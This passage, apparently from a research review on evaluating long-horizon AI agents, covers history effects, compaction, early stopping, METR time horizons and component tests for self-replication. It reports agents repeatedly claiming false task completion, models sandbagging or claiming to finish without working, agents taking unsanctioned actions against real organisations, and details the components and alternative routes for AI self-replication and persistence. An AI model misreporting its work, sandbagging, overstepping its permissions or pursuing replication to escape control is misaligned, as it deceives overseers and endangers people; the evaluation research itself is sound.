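| GPT-5.5 | 28.1% | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.1% | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29.6% | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
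| GPT-6 Astra | 31.6% | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Human projects (average) | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The newer models have hardly improved on GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra passed both new and old tests at 32 stages, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5, although its code was half as verbose as GPT-5.5's and less verbose than the average human project's.

Cleaner code also doesn't seem to bring more success within these problems. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which kinds of wasteful code to avoid, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed both new and old tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models they tested, agents given such instructions started with cleaner code, but it got worse about as fast as it did without them. Over three to eight stages, unmet requirements and broken features probably hurt an agent's results more than untidy code does. Untidiness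 may do more harm over dozens of changes, when the agent has to find its way around a much larger program.

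## Do length and history themselves change how an agent works?

An agent that reaches the third of four repairs with sound code still differs from one that starts there, because it can see a long record of its own messages and commands, some of them mistaken, and may know that a lot of work remains. The acceptance tests at segment boundaries check only the files, so they can't detect either difference.

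### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the effect of history with a simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and there were no files for the model to damage.

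In the first experiment, all but the two smallest of the seven models got the first turn right almost every time when answering without written reasoning. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, 86% of its runs would have had no mistakes by then. An evaluator who tested single additions from a fresh start and multiplied the results would therefore have greatly overestimated the success rate.

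Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the turns went on, which could be due to the growing text or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when every earlier answer was correct, so length had an effect of its own. It fell further as they added more wrong answers.

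They call this second effect self-conditioning. They say it happens because language models learn largely by predicting how a text continues, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

Length affected larger models less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. By contrast, Qwen3 models that reason before answering were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of wrong answers, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the answer right and not just to continue the text. Another possible reason is that the history left out the reasoning from earlier turns, so an agent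 whose control program keeps that reasoning might be more affected by earlier mistakes.

Other remedies worked less well. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. But a coding agent that lost its older history might forget why it had rejected a fix.

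However, self-conditioning can't explain why runs without a mistake were so rare, because it affects only runs that already contain one. For this task, the stitched estimate would be right if the canonical checkpoint included the full correct history, but not if its history were empty.

Coding agents are different because a successful run can contain many failed attempts. An agent whose third fix works passes the segment, but it starts the next one with two failed fixes in its context. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimate that 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning. The resemblance is weak evidence, since whatever caused an agent's first mistake could also have caused the later ones.

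These experiments used models from 2025, and the numbers may not hold for current agents, most of which reason before they act. Related work from 2026 supports the broader finding that the content of the history matters as well as its length. Peng and colleagues cite a study of repeated social-dilemma games, in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. The researchers replaced the visible history with invented records of cooperation and kept the prompt the same length. This restored much of the models' cooperation. The effect of history may be small on real code. In the bug chains that Jin and colleagues tested, agents that continued the same conversation fixed about as many bugs as agents that started a new one.

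### Long histories and summaries

Peng and colleagues use the term "context rot" for decline caused by growth in the text the model can see. A hundred short additions test this only mildly, because an agent can accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens in a few hours. When the history nears a set limit, many control programs compact it by replacing the older part with a summary.

Desai and colleagues found that under one control program, none of the 71 runs with compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of runs without it. If each of the 71 runs had an independent 8.9% chance of passing, all of them would fail only about once in 750 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

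But compaction may not have caused the failures either. It happens only when a run lasts long enough to fill the history, and an agent that solves the task quickly never gets that far. On one task, moving a robot-control model to another software library, failed runs used a median of 9.0 million tokens and successful ones 2.2 million. The models also differed in how much text they could read at once, from about 200,000 tokens to a million. Those that could read less would have needed compaction sooner, and they may have been weaker in other ways.

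*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in simulated business workflows. Runs with compaction completed 71.3% of their goals, compared with 37.0% for runs without it. Here selection favors the runs with compaction, because many agents gave up before their history was long enough to compact. Runs without compaction averaged 303 tool calls, compared with 1,159 for runs with it. Liu and colleagues don't conclude that compaction helped. Because of selection, Desai and colleagues' result doesn't show that compaction did harm either.

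A comparison within runs is more informative. After compaction, an agent can still see some of the earlier results it needs and can look up the others with its tools. In Liu and colleagues' workflows, agents passed the first check on a piece of work 84.5% of the time when the results it depended on were still visible, and 77.2% of the time when the summary had removed them. Retrying closed most of the gap, bringing the rates to 91.8% and 89.8%, but agents needed about twice as many extra checks when the results had been removed. The drop in first-check success was largest in document workflows, from 87.3% to 67.6%, and almost zero in research workflows. This still isn't a clean experiment, because the work that relied on older results may have been harder.

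*CompactionRL* (2026) compares trained models with and without compaction. One model, at a 64,000-token setting, solved 52.5% of a sample of coding issues without compaction and 48.2% with it. Another, at 80,000 tokens, solved 58.3% without it and 62.5% with it. Compaction removes information but also gives an agent room to continue, so these figures combine both effects.

An evaluator could measure how much compaction alone hurts performance by saving a run just before compaction and continuing copies of it, some with the full history and some with the summary. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) uses a related design that cuts successful runs at several points and compacts the history there. But its coding runs average only 8,800 tokens, far shorter than the histories agents normally need to compact. Successful runs also probably contain fewer dead ends and mistakes that a summary could carry forward.

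Compaction also affects how an evaluator should build checkpoints for a stitched estimate. If the control program would have compacted the history twice before the third repair, a checkpoint with either the complete record or an empty one tests a different situation. The summary should also come from the agent's own control program, since a summary written by the evaluator may keep facts that the agent's would lose. (Losing an instruction about what the agent must not do is a safety problem even if the agent finishes the task.)

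### Stopping with most of the work undone

*SkillHorizon* also tests what happens as tasks require more work. Its tasks come from seven simulated business environments, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. A generator links activities so that later ones need the results of earlier ones, and a scripted solution confirms that each task is possible. Liu and colleagues measure task size by the number of tokens in that solution's tool calls and their results. They ran five models on 1,050 tasks and allowed each agent more tool calls than the scripted solution used.

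The table shows averages across the five models. The last column gives the share of failed final answers that the agent submitted after completing under a quarter of the goals and using less than half of its tool-call budget.

| Size of task (tokens) | Goals completed | Tasks fully completed | Failed answers with little done and most calls unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 64K | 90.4% | 75.5% | 2.4% |
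| 64K to 128K | 80.0% | 55.7% | 5.2% |
| 128K to 256K | 71.0% | 43.7% | 15.3% |
| 256K to 512K | 57.5% | 33.6% | 31.4% |
| 512K to 1M | 46.8% | 22.3% | 54.0% |

The fall in completed goals could occur even if agents worked just as reliably on longer tasks. Document tasks, for instance, grow from 6–10 pages to 52–105. Suppose an agent completes each page 98% of the time, needs every page for the next one, and can't continue after a failure. It would complete 91% of the pages on average in an 8-page task and 49% in an 80-page task, and would finish the whole task 85% and 20% of the time. These figures are close to the table's first and last rows. The match shows only that the averages are consistent with a constant failure rate, because the real tasks aren't single chains and agents can retry.

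The last column is harder to explain this way, because those agents ended their own runs. In the largest tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a median of 96.1% of its tool calls left when it submitted a failed answer, compared with 18.1% in the smallest. The share of logistics goals it completed fell from 96.7% in the smallest tasks to 0.4% in the largest. One of the largest logistics tasks has 256 bookings, so 0.4% is about one booking. An agent that nearly always finishes the small version should get further than that before an ordinary error stops it.

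GPT-5.6 Sol stopped early too. In one document task, it completed 11 of 81 pages, used 172 of its 1,715 tool calls and submitted a final answer. When the control program prompted it to confirm, it submitted again without doing any more work. Its history had not reached the 200,000 tokens that trigger compaction, so a bad summary can't be the cause. The amount of work remaining may have mattered more than its history.

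Separate segments would miss this kind of failure, because an agent that receives one page at a time cannot stop with 70 pages left. The coding agent in the earlier example has an 80% chance of success at each repair. If it declares the job finished after the second repair in 30% of the runs that would otherwise succeed, full runs succeed 29% of the time, while the product baseline is still 41%. The horizon residual is 0.36, even though neither the code nor the agent's skill at any repair has changed.

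Early stopping depends heavily on the control program. When Liu and colleagues reran 50 finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, its successes rose from 9 to 42 and its failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. The two set-ups also differed in their tools and in how they managed history, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. But it does show that a low score under one control program isn't a fixed limit of the model.

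Of the 660 unsolved runs in the July version of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, 79% reached the 90-minute time limit and 19% ended because the agent stopped. In 14 runs, the agent stopped after earning at least 0.75 of the available credit. Seven models did so on the same legal task, each with about 20 minutes left. Most of the runs that timed out were far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model.

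In the October version, the control program checks each claim that the task is complete and makes the agent continue if the claim is false, so Li and colleagues could count premature claims without letting them end the run. GPT-6 Astra first claimed to be finished after a median of 7 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol after 8. On tasks they never solved, GPT-6 Astra made an average of 24 false claims and GPT-5.6 Sol made 17. Across all models, 92% of claims came from runs that never passed, partly because an agent can repeat a false claim many times in three hours.

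The rule seems to have been useful. GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks than any other model, with a median solution time of 24 minutes, so it must often have succeeded after a premature claim. A control program that accepted the first claim would have recorded many of those runs as failures. But a rejection tells the agent that something is still wrong, and an agent in real use may not get that information. If only the full runs or only the segments include such rejections, the residual will partly measure the difference in feedback.

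Desai and colleagues classified 526 failures by their main cause and found fewer cases of early stopping. Submissions that didn't work made up 41.6% of the failures, timeouts 31.4%, premature stops 7.6% and poor checking 4.0%. They also found some sign of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526. That finding can't explain much, because an agent that submits broken work has almost by definition not checked it well enough. A better test would give agents more time or better tools for checking and measure how many of the failures disappear.

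### Does work get worse as a run goes on?

Desai and colleagues argue that agents' behaviour degrades within a long history, partly because agents repeat themselves. Under Anthropic's Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest series of identical tool calls grew. It also fell steadily under two of the four other control programs. But an agent that is already stuck will probably repeat itself, so repetition may be a symptom of failure rather than a result of the long history.

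Agents can also start repeating commands before they have much history. In Li and colleagues' reconstruction tasks, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands in the first 40 steps repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of this repetition is ordinary work, such as running the same test after each edit.

Agents also keep making progress late in a run. The average score on Li and colleagues' tasks rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. Even among runs that never succeeded, every model's average was higher after three hours than after one. Progress slowed later on, but this may be only because agents do the easy parts first. A fair comparison would give an agent the same piece of work early in one run and late in another.

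### Telling the explanations apart

Several explanations for why agents fail on long tasks predict the same decline in success as tasks get longer, and more than one can be true. Each suggests a different experiment.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More steps give ordinary errors more chances | Test every segment from a checkpoint and multiply the success rates within each task | Full runs succeed about as often as predicted |
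| Longer tasks are vaguer and need more judgement | Give the agent the same segment with a precise specification | It succeeds more often, even from a clean checkpoint |
| Longer tasks need specialist knowledge | Supply the relevant reference material | It succeeds more often, even from a clean checkpoint |
| The visible history makes later work harder | Keep the files the same and change the history | It does worse with its own history than with a short, accurate one |
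| The agent manages long jobs badly | Keep the files and history the same and change how much work remains | It stops sooner or checks less when more work remains |

If the evaluator has tested every segment of the actual task, the stitched estimate already reflects the effects of extra steps, vague requirements and missing knowledge. There can still be a residual between that estimate and the result on the full task, because short segments remove the conditions that cause an agent to be harmed by its history or to manage a long job poorly.

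To test the effect of history, Peng and colleagues recommend comparing runs that keep the agent's history with runs where the evaluator has reset, compressed or repaired it. For the coding agent, the evaluator would start every run of the third repair from the same code. One group of runs would keep the agent's own history, and a second would get a history of the same length with the mistakes corrected. The difference in results between these groups would measure the effect of earlier mistakes. A third group would get a short note with the same useful facts, and comparing it with the second would measure the effect of length. An empty history would be a poor substitute for the note because it would also remove what the agent has learned about the program.

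The effect of remaining work needs a separate test. The evaluator could give the agent the third repair with identical code and history, telling it in some runs that this is the last job and in others that twenty more will follow. If the agent passes the repair less often when it expects more work, or skips its final checks, the length of the task ahead has changed how it works. The evaluator should also let the runs continue past the third repair, because an agent might complete it equally well in both cases and then stop before the fourth.

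## What do time horizons measured on shorter tasks say about longer ones?

An evaluator can predict how an agent will do on a long task from its results on other, shorter tasks, without running it on the long task either in full or in segments. The best-known method uses METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Whether those horizons help predict success on a job of several weeks depends on how success rates change beyond the longest tasks METR has tested.

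### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to write a much faster version of a tool that tests trading strategies on past data.

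Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours, to give each task a length. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate for the 21 tasks without any. They ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and marked each run as pass or fail. For tasks with a continuous score, a run passes if its score reaches a threshold based on human performance.

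The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results. If t is the length of a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve against the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from ten to twenty. Many tasks come in families of similar ones, and Kwa and colleagues weight them so that a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

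The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes.

METR measures the success rate on the eight-hour trading tool by running agents on the whole task, not by joining segments together. The 56-minute conversion program is a separate task, not the first hour of the trading tool. The curve smooths the results of full runs on different tasks within the range of lengths tested, and is an extrapolation beyond it.

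The curve can therefore differ from a stitched estimate. Suppose each of the coding agent's four repairs would take a person 30 minutes. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the curve above gives a 77% chance of success on a 30-minute task and 50% on a two-hour one. Multiplying the four repairs' 77% chances together gives only 35%. The two-hour figures need not match, because METR's two-hour tasks aren't chains of four of its 30-minute tasks.

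### A constant chance of failure

Only one kind of curve always agrees with multiplication, and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed it in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord suggested that METR's results could be explained by a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of work, given no failure so far. If it stays the same throughout a task and across tasks, success halves every time the length increases by h, like the amount left of a radioactive substance:

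P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and an agent that fails any one of them fails the whole task. This is the product baseline with equal success rates, except that task length is measured in minutes of human work instead of segments.

The model predicts an agent's time horizon at any success rate from its 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is two hours, the 80% horizon is the length t, in minutes, at which 2^(−t/120) equals 0.8. That is 120 × log₂(1.25), or about 39 minutes. The 90% horizon is about 18 minutes, and the 99% horizon is less than two minutes.

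Later fits to METR's results let the hazard rate fall as tasks get longer. A Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose failure rate changes with age, allows this by replacing t/h in Ord's formula with (t/h)^k. The hazard rate falls if k is less than 1. METR's logistic curve also implies a falling hazard rate when β is less than 1. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a two-hour horizon, with an illustrative k of 0.6.

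| Length of task | Constant hazard rate | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | Logistic curve, β = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| 39 minutes | 80% | 70% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 20 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
| 40 hours | 0.0001% | 1.5% | 7% |

The three predictions are within ten percentage points of each other for a 39-minute task, but for a 40-hour task, a working week, the logistic curve predicts a chance of success about 70,000 times higher than the constant hazard rate does.

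At first sight, the horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured suggest that an agent's hazard rate falls as a task goes on. If the rate were constant, every agent's 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but they found a ratio of between four and six.

However, that ratio depends partly on the choice of curve. METR (2026) explains that the logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. If an agent fails a few of them for reasons unrelated to length, the fitted curve becomes shallower everywhere, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternative fits raise the 80% horizon by up to 100% and cut the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Doubling the 80% horizon alone would reduce a ratio of 5 to 2.5, below the 3.1 implied by a constant hazard rate, so the ratio is weak evidence against Ord's model.

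Another comparison of the two curve shapes was also inconclusive. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both an exponential decline and METR's logistic curve to AI results on Project Euler's mathematical programming problems. Both curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar time horizons. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary of the results, not as an explanation of how a model's reasoning fails on harder problems.

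### Two tasks of the same length

The results on individual tasks are harder to reconcile with a single hazard rate. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. It reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

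GPT-5's six runs on a task all ended the same way for about two-thirds of these tasks. If GPT-5 had the same hazard rate on every task, its chance of success on each would lie between 40% and 63%, and all six runs would end the same way at most 7% of the time.

Drew Nguyen, a statistician, and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models and METR's 228 tasks. If each run succeeded independently with the probability that a logistic curve gives for a task of that length, the runs would all succeed or all fail for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual share was 83%. The 60% is high because it includes tasks far too easy or far too hard for the model, where every run should end the same way.

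Like the early failures in *LongCLI-Bench*, these differences can make a constant hazard rate appear to fall. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 50% at 2.4 hours. An evaluator who assumed one constant rate would then predict 1% success at 16 hours, but the true figure is 12.5%, because the agent still completes a quarter of the tasks with the eight-hour half-life. An evaluator therefore can't use an apparent fall in the hazard rate across tasks to correct the rate within a single task.

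The differences also make a horizon less useful for predicting success on one particular task. Under the GPT-5 figures, if the model succeeds half the time on the variable third of tasks, its chance of succeeding on an unfamiliar two-hour task is 50%. The chance that a second run on the same task succeeds is 83% after one success and 17% after one failure. One run on the task is therefore more informative than a very precise estimate of the horizon. Results on segments of the task can also help show which kind of task it is, which can't be determined from its length alone.

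### How far the measurements reach

METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, which changed its horizon estimates considerably. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. With older models' horizons falling and newer ones' rising, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although both estimates used mostly the same models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

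Kwa and colleagues had already noted that errors like these tend to affect all models in the same direction. Tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty, so a suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for their length raises every model's measured horizon. They were more confident in the growth rate than in the horizon of any particular model.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. On tasks lasting a minute or more, people failed in 272 of the 558 attempts that Kwa and colleagues collected, and METR leaves failed attempts out of its averages. Someone who gave up after six hours would presumably have needed longer to finish, so the recorded lengths are probably too short. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every task's length by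 the same factor multiplies all the horizons by that factor and doesn't change their growth rate.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel out in this way. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, though ErnestScribbler could not test this. Stronger people would finish sooner, so the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating how fast horizons grow.

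METR's curve is based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models. The flexible curve predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better on all 12 of their measures. It is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase in length within that range adds little difficulty.

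Outside that range the relation is close to a straight line, and for the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide. That supports METR's horizons for those models within the range it tested. But METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks would follow the same line. If difficulty stops rising with task length for a stretch beyond 30 hours, a small improvement could raise a model's horizon from days to weeks. If difficulty rises more steeply there, horizons could stop growing even while the models keep improving. A straight line fitted to shorter tasks can't predict either change.

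METR's warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable applied to the January suite. The November update added harder tasks with checkable answers, and Kinniment and colleagues measured the 27-hour horizons on these. They estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months Kwa and colleagues estimated for 2019 to 2025. The best public models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

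### From a day's work to several weeks'

Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that horizons would reach a month of work, which they define as 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the 50% horizon continues to double every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach a month in September 2027. If the 80% horizon remains a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it will reach a month around May 2028.

If present horizons were too high by a factor of ten, these dates would be only a year later, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. The same error matters far more to someone deciding what to give an agent today, since a true horizon of 2.7 hours covers a very different set of jobs from one of 27 hours. Both calculations also assume that the trend and the relation between human time and difficulty will not change, and testing that would require many tasks that long. Three human attempts at each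 of twenty 160-hour tasks would take 9,600 hours, nearly four times the human work behind the original horizons. An agent's success rate on those tasks would still be uncertain by more than ten percentage points in either direction.

Longer tasks of the same kind would also leave out much of the work people do in a month. METR's tasks are self-contained, with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the people it times start out knowing little about the project. Kwa and colleagues measured how much knowing the project matters on some of METR's own software issues. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, and agents did about as well as the contractors' times would suggest. By that measure, a two-hour horizon corresponds to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work.

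Kwa and colleagues also scored their tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved about as fast on both. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without necessarily slowing its growth, though all the tasks, including the messier ones, could be scored automatically.

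Most jobs also involve working with other people, which METR points out when explaining why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate those jobs. An engineer on a month-long project may have to find out what a client wants, wait for another team's decision, and then change the plan. One person's working time is a poor measure of such a project, and a suite of tasks that agents do alone contains no examples of this kind of work to extrapolate from.

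Longer projects also tend to require more decisions that nobody can check quickly. The November update included some work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning on code and mathematics because a program can check the answer. It is harder to use on a choice such as which research direction to follow, because months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was right. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but calculating a time horizon requires a pass or a fail for every run.

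Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is already very large. Naam compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. Naam's numbers imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

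Naam estimated the METR horizons in this comparison by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The human times may not be comparable either. If the companies' figures use the time of employees who know the code, the difference between maintainers' and contractors' times could alone account for a factor of 5 to 18. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. For an agent with a constant hazard rate and a 50% horizon of two hours on feasible tasks, the 80% horizon falls from 39 minutes to about 10 if 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible. These objections could explain much of the gap between the companies' horizons and METR's, but they also show that a horizon measured on well-specified tasks is weak evidence about a company's ordinary work.

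Epoch AI, the research group behind that index, has tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. People grade the results against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. In October the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, with partial credit.

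*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for an agent to notice during a long project that its work was not good enough.

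Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher on Epoch's own tasks. An evaluator who had only the two models' benchmark results would have expected them to score about the same. However, these tasks come from one organisation, and they don't measure how success changes with task length.

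## What can component tests show about dangerous capabilities?

METR and Epoch AI can give an agent a whole task and see how it does, but an evaluator can't safely do that to find out whether an agent could copy itself across the internet and stay out of human control. Even ordinary tests of hacking ability can go wrong. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a security challenge that AISI ran 122 times in 2026 with access to the open internet. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

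Evaluators therefore split a dangerous task into components, test each in a closed environment, and use the results to estimate how well the agent could do the whole task. They usually want an upper limit on what the agent could do, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know that the danger is small more than it needs to know the exact size.

### Splitting replication into parts

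The most detailed example is AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025. AISI listed what an agent would need to replicate itself without human help, then divided each requirement into smaller ones until it could test them all. This produced four capabilities and 20 families of tasks. Engineers use a similar procedure, fault tree analysis, to work out how a machine could fail. AISI tested seven models, using simulated versions of outside services where it could.

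| Capability | Example of a task | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) | Copy weights from a server with security measures | Models struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining money and computing power | Open an account with a cloud provider, or pass a simulated identity check | Models handled clear interfaces well, but failed the identity check |
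| Replicating onto new computers | Create a working copy that can then do the same | Models struggled |
| Persistence | Keep control of a network of machines | Models struggled to set up lasting deployments from scratch |

The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest variants. These are pass@10 scores, which count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. They don't establish AISI's claim that the latest models could "reliably succeed" at many of the subtasks. If attempts are independent, a model with a 6.7% chance of success per attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

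According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 families, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at replicating or persisting. An average of 60% is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could replicate, because that depends most on the component it is worst at.

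Researchers have since tested newer models on simplified versions of the whole process. In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents had to break into a vulnerable machine and start a working copy there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version from start to finish. An evaluator who tested only single steps would have had trouble telling the small models from those that could do the whole process.

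### What a failed component rules out

AISI says of the tasks in RepliBench that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". But it has said elsewhere that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself.

Some probability explains why. Suppose the agent needs every one of the components C₁ to Cₙ, whichever way it goes about the task. Its chance of completing the whole can't exceed its chance at the hardest part:

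P(whole) ≤ min[P(C₁), …, P(Cₙ)].

An agent that passes one such component 5% of the time will complete the whole task at most 5% of the time, however good it is at the rest. The evaluator doesn't have to know how the components depend on one another. Success gives a much weaker guarantee:

P(whole) ≥ P(C₁) + … + P(Cₙ) − (n − 1).

If four components each succeed 75% of the time, this lower limit is zero. In 100 runs, each component could fail in a different 25, so every run would include a failure. If the failures all fall in the same 25 runs, the other 75 succeed. The product baseline of 32% is one possibility between 0% and 75%.

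The upper limit also depends on the agent doing no better in a real attempt than in the test, whereas the lower limit depends on it doing no worse. The first condition is the transport assumption that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe. RepliBench's tasks are simpler than their real counterparts, and an agent in a real attempt would have to build on its own earlier work. Both differences make the upper limit easier to believe and the lower limit harder to believe.

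Even so, the upper limit doesn't hold if the agent has another route. An agent that can't pass an identity check can't open an account with a cloud provider that requires the check, but it doesn't need an account to use a machine it has broken into. Palisade's agents copied a publicly available model, so they didn't have to take weights from a developer's servers. Zhou and Freeman consider replication across cheap household devices, which would not need a datacentre. When there are two routes, the agent's chance of success is at most the sum of the limits on each, so a 5% limit on the route through a cloud provider is of little use if the limit on the other is 60%. For each route, the evaluator has to find a component that blocks the agent, and can't be sure of having thought of every route.

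A model may also fail a component because the evaluator's setup limits its performance. AISI spent two weeks improving the control program around one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of security tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The model then needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach 25% success as it had with an unoptimised program. In other cases, a model may fail because it isn't trying, which is not evidence that it lacks the ability. During the RepliBench tests, some models claimed to have finished without doing anything, and others identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue. AISI has found that models can deliberately underperform when told to, though by late 2025 it had not detected any doing so unprompted.

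Repeated attempts weaken the limit in two ways. First, if an agent fails ten out of ten attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and it takes 299 failures in a row to lower that bound to 1%. Second, an agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts, and one success may be enough for replication.

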